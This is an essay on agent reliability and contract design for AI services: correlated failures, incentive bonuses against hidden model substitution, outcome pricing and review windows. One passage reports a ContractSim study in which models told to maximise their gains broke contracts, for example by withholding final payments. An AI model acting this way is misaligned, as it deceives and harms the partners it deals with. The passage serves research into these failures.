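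Correlated failures are especially damaging when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents in which the first hands its work to the second. The main experiment covered 18,000 tasks and used fixed rules to decide whether each agent had met its requirements, so no grading model could add errors. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916.

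Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail on 5% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.916, both would fail on 0.05² + 0.916 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.6%, of tasks. The reviewer would then add almost no protection, but a client who multiplied the two failure rates would think the reviewer had cut the risk by a factor of 20.

Some of the joint failures probably came from the handoff, because the second agent received the first one's work. Shared weaknesses also contributed, since the correlation fell significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second copy with a different model. Using a model from a different company did not significantly change the correlation further. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, and the 90.0% applies to one small model. A client should therefore measure how often its own agents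 fail together before relying on one to check another.

### Many steps, one result

Long tasks have a similar problem, because one bad step can spoil the result. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

If we don't assume independence, the same ten steps could all succeed on anywhere from 50% to 95% of tasks. The rate is 50% if no task has more than one failed step, because the ten 5% failure rates then add up, and 95% if all ten steps fail on the same tasks. Failures that occur together therefore raise the success rate of a chain in which every step must succeed, but they make a backup less useful, because a backup helps only if it works when the main agent doesn't.

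Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the success rates of individual steps alone often can't guarantee that the whole chain will ever succeed. With m steps, the guaranteed minimum success rate for the chain is zero whenever the steps' average success rate is below 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four steps. They also prove that if an analyst assumes the wrong form of dependence between steps, more data narrows the interval around a wrong answer, until the interval almost never contains the true reliability.

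Their alternative is to measure how often steps succeed together and then calculate the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. Suppose three steps each succeed 90% of the time. The overall success rate could then be anywhere from 70% to 90%. If the client also knows that each pair of steps succeeds together 88% of the time, the range narrows to 86% to 88%. The full method also allows for sampling error in each measurement. It searches all combinations of success and failure with a linear program, a standard technique for finding a minimum under constraints. On data from a four-step chain, increasing the number of measurements from 10 to 14 raised the guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%.

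A client who can run the whole chain and grade the final result can more simply treat the chain as one agent and count its successes. The dependence between steps then no longer matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide an e-process for this that doesn't require independent runs either. It tests whether the chain's chance of success, given all earlier results, stays at or below a stated rate. Ten copies on one task should still count as one bet, because after nine have succeeded the tenth is very likely to succeed too.

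### How many firms rely on automated checks?

Some organisations already let automated tests decide whether an agent's work goes live. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In August, among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% said they allowed certain changes to live systems on automated checks alone, and 24% said they were building towards this within a year. Together these groups made up 56% of such respondents, compared with 75% in July.

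The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of their organisations used no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to the consultancy Renascence's briefing *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), but the number that used agents isn't known. If the share was the same as in August, about 91 did. The fall of 19 percentage points is then about three times its standard error of 6.4 points. It would still be statistically significant if only 26 of the July enterprises used agents.

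Sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation treats both groups as random samples. They were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the surveys can't show that firms in general became more cautious. The share of respondents who made the final decision on AI purchases also rose from 44% to 53%, but this doesn't explain the fall, because support within that group dropped from 88% to 61%. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put support at two-thirds in an earlier survey of 157 enterprises. That figure seems to include respondents without agents, so it doesn't extend the trend.

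Plumb also reports that 61% of the August respondents whose organisations test before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then fail a customer in the past year. This is weaker evidence against the tests than it may seem, because an agent that passed a demanding test of 99% reliability could still be expected to fail about ten times in its first 1,000 customer tasks.

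## How should a client pay when effort is hidden and outcomes are noisy?

Even with more results, a client can't tell whether the agent is weak or the provider is quietly using a cheaper model. The client can instead pay in a way that makes the better model more profitable for the provider.

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a single job. The party that the client hires has a type θ, which is its ability, and chooses an action a, which is the effort or computing it puts in. The action costs it c(θ, a). The job produces an output worth Z(θ, a) to the client, which tends to rise with ability and effort but also varies by chance. The client sees neither θ nor a, so the payment p can depend only on the output:

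client's profit = Z − p(Z)

hired party's profit = p(Z) − c(θ, a)

The client offers a payment rule. The other party accepts or refuses it and, if it accepts, chooses its action. Either side can walk away with zero, so both must expect a profit to agree. A fixed fee gives the other party no reason to work harder, because extra effort would raise its costs without raising its pay.

In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that payment should depend on any signal that carries information about effort beyond what the output reveals, which is called his informativeness result. Suppose a booking agent fails on a day when the airline's website was down. The provider didn't cause the outage, but payment should take it into account because it makes low effort a less likely cause of the failure. Other agents' results on the same task are useful for the same reason. A coin toss carries no information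 about effort, so basing payment on it would only add risk. Both sides must also be able to check the signal, which rules out a token count that only the provider can see.

### Who responds to the payment?

In the one-job model, a single party has the ability, chooses the effort and receives the money. With AI agents, these roles are split. The AI model has the ability, but the provider chooses the model, sets its computing budget and the price, and collects the fee. The client's payment therefore mainly influences the provider.

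The usual ways of paying give providers poor incentives. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that a subscription can reward a provider for settling for lower quality, because its income stays the same while its costs fall. Payment per token makes some sense because the cost of producing text grows roughly with its length, but it rewards unnecessary text and doesn't stop the provider from using a cheaper model than the client expects.

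A provider can even charge more for identical text, because software can split a word into tokens in several ways. For example, "running" can be one token or two, "run" and "ning". *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider's revenue is proportional to the number of tokens it reports, so the provider gains by reporting a longer split than the model produced. Requiring the provider to disclose the model's probabilities for each next token doesn't remove this incentive, but it makes cheating more difficult because the longest plausible split is then, in general, too hard to find efficiently.

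It is less clear whether the model itself responds to rewards. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a single-author preprint, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, for a total of 240 runs. Adding incentive wording to the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), although an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. A policy that allotted more computing, which the provider controls, did raise success on the hardest kind of task, from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that price, extra computing gives more successes for the money only if the original success rate is below 1/4.8, or 21%.

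There is also evidence that models can act strategically. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) built ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a supplier negotiate a contract and carry it out over 11 weeks. They told Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise their own gains. Against partners that kept to the contract, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As the customer, it typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the rate, but forbidding the models to be the first to break a contract, or telling them that the two sides would deal again, cut it to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

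The two experiments are compatible because Sajja and colleagues made money the model's goal, whereas Su added talk of rewards to a task that the model was already trying to complete. A model doesn't pay for its own computing, so it has no obvious reason to save effort unless its training or instructions supply one. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider could create such a reason by training its agent to maximise the company's profits. A client should therefore design its payment to influence the provider, and treat the model's instructions as another of the provider's hidden choices.

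Penalties aimed at the model also fail when an agent exists for only one task, as Ye and Tan (2026) observe many do in *Agent Contracts*, because there is no agent to penalize afterwards. They propose hard limits on tokens, time and money instead, and cite a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A limit would have stopped that loop, but it can't make a provider spend enough, which is the problem when a provider uses a cheap model and blames its failures on bad luck.

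### A bonus for each success

Suppose a provider has a weak model that costs 1 per task and succeeds half the time, and a strong model that costs 4 and succeeds 80% of the time. The client wants the strong model but can't see which one the provider uses. The client can withhold payment but can't fine the provider, a restriction economists call limited liability.

If the client pays a bonus B for each success, the provider's expected profit per task is 0.8B − 4 with the strong model and 0.5B − 1 with the weak one. The strong model is at least as profitable when 0.3B ≥ 3, or B ≥ 10. At exactly 10 the two are equally profitable, so in practice a client would pay slightly more to make the strong model the more profitable choice.

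With a bonus of 10, the client expects to pay 8 per task, or 40 for five tasks. The strong model costs the provider 20 for the five, so half of the payment is profit, or 4 per task. The client has to leave the provider this profit because the weak model, which succeeds half the time, would also earn 4 per task. Fines would remove the profit. If the provider received 6 for a success and paid 4 for a failure, the difference would still be 10, but the client's expected payment would fall to 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 per task, which just covers the cost of the strong model.

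The smallest bonus that works is the extra cost of the strong model divided by the extra probability of success. A better signal of effort therefore lowers the client's bill. Suppose the strong model's work passes a harder check 60% of the time and the weak model's work passes it 20% of the time. The bonus for passing that check needs to be only 3/0.4, or 7.5, and the expected payment falls from 8 to 4.5. The strong model's work earns the bonus less often than before, but the check separates the two models better.

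To use the formula, the client must also know the weak model's success rate. If that rate is 60% rather than 50%, the bonus has to be 15, and a client that offers 10 will get the weak model. By the sample-size formula for comparing two agents, distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 380 tasks per agent. The client may not have access to the weak model, in which case it must rely on published results or guess.

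### One bonus for several tasks

The client can pay less by judging several tasks together. Suppose it pays a single bonus, and only if all five tasks succeed. The strong model has a 32.8% chance of earning it (0.8⁵) and the weak model a 3.1% chance (0.5⁵). The provider needs 20 to cover the cost of the strong model, so the bonus must be 20/0.328, or about 61. The expected payment is then 20, half of what separate bonuses cost.

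With this bonus, a provider using the weak model would earn an average of 1.9 and spend 5, for an average loss of 3.1. The weak model succeeds by luck on a single task almost as often as the strong one succeeds, but it rarely does so five times in a row. The scheme also helps when quality is hidden, because a provider with only the weak model would refuse this contract, though it would accept a bonus of 10 per success.

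The client needs fewer than five tasks. The table gives the smallest perfect-record bonus that covers the provider's costs and makes the provider choose the strong model.

| Tasks judged together | Bonus for a perfect record | Chance that the strong model earns it | Expected payment per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 80% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 64% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 51% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 33% | 4.0 |

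With three tasks, the client already pays no more than the strong model costs. More tasks only make the provider's income more erratic. An honest provider on the five-task contract would receive nothing two times out of three, which a small company might not survive.

A client that judges five tasks together can allow one failure. The strong model succeeds at four or more tasks 73.7% of the time and the weak model 18.8% of the time. A bonus of about 27.3 is then enough, and the expected payment is 20.1. The client pays an extra 0.1, and the provider gets paid about three times in four.

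These calculations assume that the provider chooses one model for the whole batch before it sees any results. Suppose instead that it does the tasks one by one and knows at once whether each has succeeded. If it needs five successes out of five, one failure rules out the bonus, and the provider is then better off using the weak model for the remaining tasks. The chance of at least one failure in the first four tasks is 59%. On average, the provider would use the strong model for only 3.4 of the five tasks, and the client would get 3.5 successes instead of 4. The client would still pay 20 on average, of which 4.9 would now be profit for the provider.

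The client can send all the tasks at once and withhold the results until the end. This won't work if the provider can check its own output, as a coding agent often can by running the tests. A bonus for each success still works in that case, because the next success is worth 10 whatever happened before. The client therefore pays more for an incentive that still works after bad luck, unless it can use the prospect of future work as an incentive, as in repeated contracts.

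### Why good contracts resemble hypothesis tests

A client that pays only for good results is testing whether the provider used the strong model. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) formalizes this connection between payment and testing for a client that pays a company to train a classifier, such as a model that decides which patients a hospital should admit. The company secretly chooses how many training examples to buy. The client then measures the classifier's accuracy on a fresh sample and bases the payment on the result.

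With two possible levels of effort, the smallest-budget contract is all-or-nothing. If higher accuracy is always stronger evidence of high effort, the company gets the full payment above an accuracy threshold and nothing below it. Finding this contract is equivalent to finding the best statistical test between two hypotheses. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that test compares how probable the result is under each hypothesis, using the same ratio that Wald's test accumulates after every task.

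Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, extended the result to a provider with several language models. Let TP be the probability of paying when the provider uses the best model (the power of the test) and FP the highest probability of paying when it uses any other. For a client that knows the largest cost difference it may have to offset,

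smallest possible maximum payment = cost difference / (TP − FP)

smallest possible expected payment = cost difference / (1 − FP/TP)

where each line uses the test that makes its own result smallest. For one task in the example, the first formula gives 3/(0.8 − 0.5), or 10, and the second gives 3/(1 − 0.5/0.8), or 8. For five tasks, paying for at least four successes gives the lowest maximum payment, 15/(0.737 − 0.188), or 27.3. Paying only for a perfect record gives the lowest expected payment. The formula puts this at 16.6, but the provider would refuse it because the strong model costs 20. (The published formula assumes that the cheapest option costs nothing, which guarantees that the provider will accept.)

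A client usually doesn't know what a model costs to run, but it can set the payment for the largest plausible cost difference, which also works for smaller ones. Using Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, the researchers calculated that this raised the payment by about 15% on two sets of programming problems. On a set of conversations, the paper reports that the lowest maximum payment rose by only 1.7%, but its figures of $6.16 and $6.63 per million tokens imply 7.6%.

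Payments were higher for the easier of the two programming sets because the models' success rates were closer together there. A client therefore can't set the bonus from the difficulty of its work alone. For the conversations, where a grading model scored answers from 1 to 10, some of the best contracts paid nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for most and an extra amount for the best. Three payment levels are easier to explain to a provider than a different price for every score.

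Both works fix the number of results in advance, but many clients can cancel a service whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies contracts whose end depends on the results. It finds that the best contracts take the form of e-processes, the running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever the client stops. For the two models in the example, the measure starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, after each success and by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, after each failure. Its average stays at 1 with the weak model, whatever rule the client uses to stop, and grows by 36% per task with the strong model. If payment is proportional to this measure, one early failure reduces the provider's stake but doesn't eliminate it. After several failures, though, the stake could be too small to justify the strong model's cost.

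### When the provider chooses both model and effort

Real providers can also vary how long a model works on a task. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, studied a provider that secretly chooses both a model and a token budget and receives a fixed share α of the output's value. This is a bonus per success in another form. Accuracy q rises quickly with the first useful tokens and then levels off:

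q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how fast it gets there, and x is the number of tokens it uses beyond an initial stretch that produces no correct answers. The provider keeps adding tokens until the last one costs as much as it earns. If a token costs c, this happens at

x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c)

A larger share therefore leads the provider to use more tokens, but each increase improves accuracy less than the one before. At a certain share, it can also become best for the provider to switch models. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. They set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller one's. At that price ratio, the provider should switch to the larger model once the share reaches 36.7%.

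The fitted curves imply that accuracy jumps from about 47% to 70% when the share reaches 36.7%. The client would then keep 63% of the value, or about 45 on a scale where perfect work is worth 100. With the smaller model, it could offer a share of only 14%, but it would keep about 37, so it does better by paying just enough to trigger the switch. If it cut the share slightly below 36.7% to save money, accuracy would drop back to about 47%, and the client might wrongly blame bad luck.

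For some pairs of models, no share of the output's value is large enough to prompt a switch. With the smaller Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, the switching point was 133% of that value. The reasoning model was more accurate but used about a thousand tokens before it produced any correct answers.

Sreenivas and Larson also had a simple learning program play the provider, without giving it the curves. It found switching points that were generally close to the predicted ones, such as 40.9% for the two Llama models. However, the models were small, and the researchers chose most of the prices so that a switch would occur. The client could also check every answer perfectly and at no cost, which few clients can do.

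### Paying for a closer look

A careful check distinguishes good work from bad more reliably than a quick one, but the client has to pay for it. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) studied contracts in which the client looks at a cheap signal before deciding whether to buy an expensive inspection. They consider payment a more promising remedy than detection, because auditors checking for model substitution have found it hard to recognise a swapped model from its answers alone.

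One test case used 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, the best of which was GPT-4o. The client first checked whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and could then inspect it by having a human compare it with a reference answer. In the best contract, the client inspected only the short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that beat the reference, and paid $0.03 for each long answer. This contract led the provider to use GPT-4o and gave the client an average net gain of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without selective inspection. This assumes that an answer better than the reference is worth $2 to the client.

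The cheapest model tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so a short answer that people liked was good evidence that the provider had used the better model. This explains why the contract pays for long answers unread. It would probably stop working if providers learned to shorten the cheap model's answers, an option the study leaves out.

In the other case, which used coding tasks, the client ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, it was best to run the extra ones after both initial tests had passed, to confirm the success. At a higher price it was better to run them after both had failed, and at a still higher price it was best to run none. Inspection can also cost so much that the client gains nothing from the deal, as when good work is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, and only an inspection costing 1 can identify it.

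A client can encourage effort by inspecting tasks at random, but the schemes that save the most money are impractical. Suppose an inspection costs 5 and always reveals whether the provider used the strong model, which costs 4. The client could inspect one task in ten and pay 40 if it finds the strong model. The provider would expect 4 per task with the strong model and nothing with the weak one, and the client's total cost would be 4.5 per task. With one inspection in a hundred and a payment of 400, the cost would fall to 4.05. The researchers prove that no scheme is the cheapest, because the client can always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment. No real provider would work for an enormous payment that it almost never receives, and the client would be tempted to skip the inspection. A more practical rule is that an inspection can only reduce the payment, as when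 a closer look at some code reveals a security flaw.

The best adaptive contract is easy to compute when there are few models to choose from or when the two checks are independent. In general, no efficient method is likely to find a contract close to the best one. A client with one or two checks can just compare the possible plans.

### Agents that negotiate their own terms

Clients may eventually let their agents negotiate payment for them, but results from ContractSim suggest that this is risky when outcomes are noisy. In its main setting, a caterer and a customer agree on prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language, knowing that ingredient prices can change and that food can spoil or go missing. Sajja and colleagues had three models negotiate in all nine pairings, three times in each of six environments. They then calculated each side's expected gain if both kept to the contract.

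In the four environments with little or no randomness, all nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two highly random environments, only three of the nine did so in one and seven in the other. The models reached a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, but some of those contracts left one side worse off than no deal. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them could find mutually beneficial terms even in the environment where most pairings failed.

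The models added clauses for when something went wrong, such as a lower payment after a short delivery, only if the researchers told them to. Even then, the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. The exact count of three in nine is uncertain because each pairing negotiated only three times. Still, a client has good reason to check any agreement its agent reaches in an unpredictable market.

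### What providers charge for a result

Some companies already sell results instead of tokens. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each customer question that its agent Fin resolves, according to its billing partner Stripe. Under Intercom's terms, a question counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. The company calls the second case an "assumed resolution". It charges only once per conversation, and only if Fin has given an actual answer.

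At this price, a model that resolves 80% of conversations instead of 50% earns the provider an extra 30 cents per conversation, so the provider gains from using it only if it costs less than 30 cents more to run. When each unresolved conversation leads to a staff call that costs the client $10, the client would want the better model even if it cost up to $3 more per conversation. Payment per result gives the provider a reason to improve, but how strong a reason depends on the price.

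The definition of a result matters as much as the price. Under Intercom's terms, the customer decides whether its agent, Fin, has succeeded, often by saying nothing, so a customer who gives up in frustration can count as a success. On voice calls, the client owes nothing if the caller asks for a person. But a procedure that the client has designed to end with a handoff to its staff counts as a success. Fin also judges whether sales leads meet the client's criteria, and its provider earns $9.99 for each one that does and 99 cents for each one that doesn't.

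Zendesk, a competitor, waits 72 hours for the customer to write again, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent met the request. Zendesk tells clients they pay only for requests the agent resolved without passing them to a person. This is stricter than counting every silence as a success, but the seller's verification process determines what the client owes. A client that pays this way should check a sample of the billed conversations itself, since counting failures as successes would raise its bill and weaken the provider's reason to use a better model.

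A large client may be able to negotiate its own definition of success. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that if a few companies come to dominate the market, only clients with enough bargaining power will get payment by results and the better performance that comes with it. It also describes a more hopeful outcome, in which this pricing spreads because clients like it, and notes that several prominent providers already promote it.

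## What does dealing with the same agent repeatedly add?

A client that pays for each success often has to leave the provider a large profit to stop it from using a cheaper model. If the two deal with each other for months, the client is in a stronger position, because it learns more about the agent from every result and the provider has future business to lose.

Repeated dealings can teach a client about an agent and motivate the agent's provider, but either benefit can occur without the other. A client that keeps careful records but would never switch agents learns a lot, yet gives the provider no reason to work harder. Even when a client already knows what the agent can do, the prospect of future work can discourage the provider from cutting the agent's computing budget.

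### A window of 100 tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks with its full computing budget and at 80% when the provider quietly cuts that budget. The client pays the same fee for every task, counts the failures over 100 tasks, and leaves if there are 17 or more. These 100 tasks are a review window. If the tasks are independent and the agent fails each with probability f, the chance that the client leaves is

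P(17 or more failures) = Σ C(100, k) fᵏ(1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 17 to 100

This comes to 2.1% for the 90% agent and 80.8% for the 80% agent. With a stricter threshold, the client catches more cutbacks but also loses more good agents.

| Client leaves after | Chance of dropping a 90% agent | Chance of catching an 80% agent | Average number of windows before dropping a 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
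| 13 or more failures | 19.8% | 97.5% | 5 |
| 15 or more | 7.3% | 92.0% | 14 |
| 17 or more | 2.1% | 80.8% | 49 |
| 19 or more | 0.5% | 63.8% | 220 |
| 21 or more | 0.1% | 44.1% | 1,200 |

A small risk of dropping a good agent in each window adds up over time. With the threshold at 17, the client has a 19% chance of dropping a steady 90% agent within ten windows. A client that can easily find an equally good replacement can be strict, while one that has spent months fitting an agent into its systems should be more lenient.

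Whether the threat deters the provider depends on what it would lose. Suppose it earns a profit of 1 per task on the full budget and 2 on the reduced one, so cutting back for a whole window gains it an extra 100. Suppose also that profit one window later is worth 95% as much to it as profit now, mainly because the client might leave for some unrelated reason. If V is the value of the client's business to a provider that always uses the full budget, then

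V = 100 + 0.95 × 0.979 × V

which gives a V of about 1,440. Cutting back for one window raises the chance of losing this business by 79 percentage points, at an expected cost of about 1,075. The provider would lose more than ten times what it gained.

The threat works only if the provider profits from honest work, but a small profit is enough. In this example, a profit of 0.09 per task would deter the provider from cutting back for a whole window. Without repeated dealing, the client would have to pay a bonus of 10 per success (the extra cost of 1 divided by the 0.10 increase in the probability of success), or an average of 9 per task, even if the agent cost much less to run.

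### How much slack to allow

The threshold of 17 allows for bad luck, since a 90% agent fails ten times on average. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, worked out how much allowance for bad luck such a rule needs. They wanted to explain why insurers give discounts to customers with few past claims. An insurer can't see how much care a customer takes, and a single contract that covers all damage gives the customer no reason to be careful.

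In this model, the insurer compares the customer's average past claim with the average it would expect from a careful customer. If the customer's average is no higher than the expected one plus a margin, the customer pays a low premium next time, and otherwise a penalty premium. Without a margin, a careful customer would keep paying penalties for ever, because chance would repeatedly push their average above the expected one. If the margin were fixed, the customer could always take slightly too little care without being penalised.

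Rubinstein and Yaari therefore let the margin shrink slowly as the record grows:

margin after t results = √(2λσ² ln(ln t)/t)

Here σ² is the variance of a careful customer's claims and λ is any number above 1. The law of the iterated logarithm, a result in probability theory, ensures that a careful customer's average exceeds this margin only a finite number of times. For an agent that should fail 10% of the time, σ² is 0.09. With λ just above 1, the client would accept a failure rate of up to 15.2% after 100 tasks, 11.9% after 1,000 and 10.6% after 10,000.

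Under this rule, the customer takes proper care in the long run and pays only a limited number of penalties. The proof assumes that both sides care only about their long-run average payoff, so early losses don't matter, and that the insurer always follows the rule it announced.

### Why longer windows and patience help

Real clients and providers prefer money now to money later, and either may break a promise. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, allowed for both problems. His arrangement works like this:

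1. For R tasks, the client pays a fixed fee whatever the results.
2. At the end, it compares the number of successes with a quota, Râ − B, where â is the success probability at full effort and B is the slack.
3. If the agent has met the quota, a new window begins.
4. If not, the two sides spend M tasks on the terms they would have agreed for a single job, which are worse for both. Then a new window begins.

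The fixed fee matters because Radner's agent dislikes risk, and payment by results would make its income depend partly on luck. In a repeated relationship, the review gives the agent a reason to work, so the fee can stay fixed.

The slack has to grow with the window, but more slowly than the window itself. Radner sets B = βRᵖ, with p between ½ and 1. Luck typically moves the number of successes by an amount proportional to √R, so the slack outgrows luck and an honest agent becomes less and less likely to miss the quota. Its chance of doing so is at most

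â(1 − â)/(β²R²ᵖ⁻¹)

which approaches zero as R grows. The slack per task, B/R, also approaches zero, so an agent can get away with less and less.

If the client uses a window of 1,000 tasks and leaves after 120 or more failures, it drops an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in about 2% of cases, as it did with 100 tasks and a threshold of 17. But it drops an 87% agent in about 84% of cases. With the longer window, the client detects a fall of 3 points about as reliably as it detected a fall of 10 with the shorter one.

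The drawback is that the penalty comes later, so it hardly deters a provider that cares mostly about this month's profit. Both sides therefore have to be patient. Radner proved that if they are patient enough, then with a suitable window both can get as close as they like to the outcome they could reach if effort were visible. Neither side needs a court to enforce the deal. If the client stops paying the agreed fee partway through a window, the agent reduces its effort for the rest of that window and for a further period, and the client loses more than it saved.

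### When the agent is safely ahead

An agent can have less incentive to try near the end of a fixed window. If it has failed at most six times in 90 tasks, it could fail all of the last ten and still have no more than 16 failures. A 90% agent has about a 19% chance of being in this position. An agent that has already failed 17 times after 70 tasks also has no reason to try, because the client will leave anyway.

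A provider can gain by cutting back late in a window even if its agent hasn't had a lucky start. Suppose the agent has failed eight of its first 80 tasks, exactly the expected number. If the provider cuts the budget for the last 20, the chance of reaching 17 failures rises from almost nothing to 1%. In the earlier example, the provider would save 20 and lose about 14 in expected future business. So the rule doesn't deter this late cut, even though it easily deterred the provider from cutting back for a whole window.

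Radner suggested two remedies. The client could pay the agent a share of the value of each success above the quota, so an agent that is ahead still gains from trying. It could also make the penalty longer the further the agent falls short, which gives an agent that is behind a reason to limit the shortfall. He expected both changes to help but didn't know whether they would give the best possible arrangement.

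Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that hiding the running count from the provider, so that reviews rest on results only the client can see, brings small gains. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. As δ approaches 1, the loss from hidden effort shrinks in proportion to the same power of 1 − δ whether or not the results are public. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (2024) also concludes that withholding feedback gains little. It cites an earlier result that this power is ½ in one class of games with public results. In those games, reducing the loss to a tenth would require making 1 − δ a hundred times smaller.

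The client could instead review the latest 100 tasks after every task, so the agent never has a final stretch in which it can relax. Each failure then counts against the agent for the next 100 tasks. The client would need a looser threshold, because frequent checks give an honest agent more chances to fail one by bad luck.

### Why penalties must sometimes fall on the innocent

The threat works only if the client is willing to drop a provider after a bad window, even though this seems unfair to an honest one. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed why in a model of a cartel. Each firm agrees to limit its output to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce or how strong demand is, so a low price may mean that a firm cheated or just that demand was weak.

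The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, which lowers everyone's profits, and then resume the agreement. If a firm secretly produces more, it gains immediately but makes this penalty more likely. If the firms set the trigger and the penalty correctly, the expected loss outweighs the gain and no firm cheats.

Low demand will still sometimes push the price below the trigger. Every firm then knows that nobody cheated, but they carry out the penalty anyway. If they skipped it, cheating would carry no risk, and each firm would start to overproduce.

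The same applies to a client's review. If the threat of being dropped works, every provider uses the full budget, so any provider the client drops for apparently cutting back was only unlucky. But if the client forgives a bad window because it trusts the provider, it removes the incentive that justified the trust. The client can safely excuse failures that low effort can't explain, such as those caused by a website outage. Dropping an agent after a bad window can also be worthwhile because some agents are weak.

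A milder penalty reduces the cost of these mistakes. In the 100-task example, permanent dismissal lowers the value of the client's business to an honest provider by 28%, from 2,000 to about 1,440. If the client suspends the provider for two windows instead, the value falls by only 4%, and a provider that cuts back for a whole window still loses about 140 to gain 100. A one-window suspension would be too short, because the provider would lose only about 73. But the two-window suspension is a weaker deterrent than dismissal near the end of a window. The expected loss from cutting back on the last 20 tasks falls from about 14 to 2, while the saving is still 20.

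### Why the motive to impress fades

Future business can motivate even without a review rule, if clients pay more for agents they believe to be able. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied this motive in managers, under the name of career concerns. In each period,

output = ability + effort + noise

At first nobody knows the manager's ability, including the manager. Employers pay in advance for the output they expect, so extra effort earns nothing now but can raise later wages by making the manager look more able. After each period, employers subtract the effort they expected and update their estimate of ability:

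new estimate = (h × old estimate + hₑ × (output − expected effort)) / (h + hₑ)

Here h is the precision of the current belief (1 divided by its variance), and hₑ is the precision of a single result. Each result adds hₑ to h. If h equals hₑ at the start, the first result has a weight of 1/2 in the new estimate, the second 1/3, the tenth 1/11 and the hundredth 1/101.

The manager therefore gains most from working hard early on. Employers expect this effort, so it doesn't fool them, but a manager who worked less than expected would look less able. As the record grows, one more result hardly changes the estimate of the manager's ability, so the motive to work hard disappears.

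The fading can be calculated using Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, which corrects several formulas without changing the main results. Suppose the two precisions are equal at the start and wages one period later are worth 90% as much as wages now. An extra unit of output in the first period then adds 1.56 to the present value of later wages, compared with 0.53 in the tenth period and 0.15 in the fiftieth. Effort would be efficient if the added value were exactly 1, so the manager works too hard early on and too little later.

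The motive lasts if ability keeps changing by chance, because employers then always have something new to learn. If the variance of these changes is a tenth of the noise variance, the latest result keeps a weight of 27% however long the record is, and the gain from an extra unit of output settles at 0.71 instead of falling to zero. If it is a hundredth of the noise variance, the weight settles at about 10% and the gain at 0.46.

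The two advantages of repeated dealing can therefore work against each other. The better a client knows an agent's ability, the less the provider gains from another good result. By this logic, a provider would give a new agent a generous computing budget and cut it once clients had settled on an opinion of the agent. Review windows avoid this problem because each one starts a new count. Judging an agent only by its latest few hundred tasks has a similar benefit.

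### What differs for AI agents

While a model's version and settings stay the same, an old result is as informative as a new one about the same kind of work, because the model doesn't get tired or bored. A client can therefore learn more from a long record of its work than from an equally long record of a human worker's.

At 20 tasks a day, the agent completes a window of 100 in five days. Even at an interest rate of 10% a year, money loses only about 0.1% of its value in that time, so the provider's patience depends mostly on how long it expects to keep the client. The 5% chance of losing the client in each window, assumed above, implies an average relationship of 100 days. That may be optimistic in a market where a rival can release a better model at any time.

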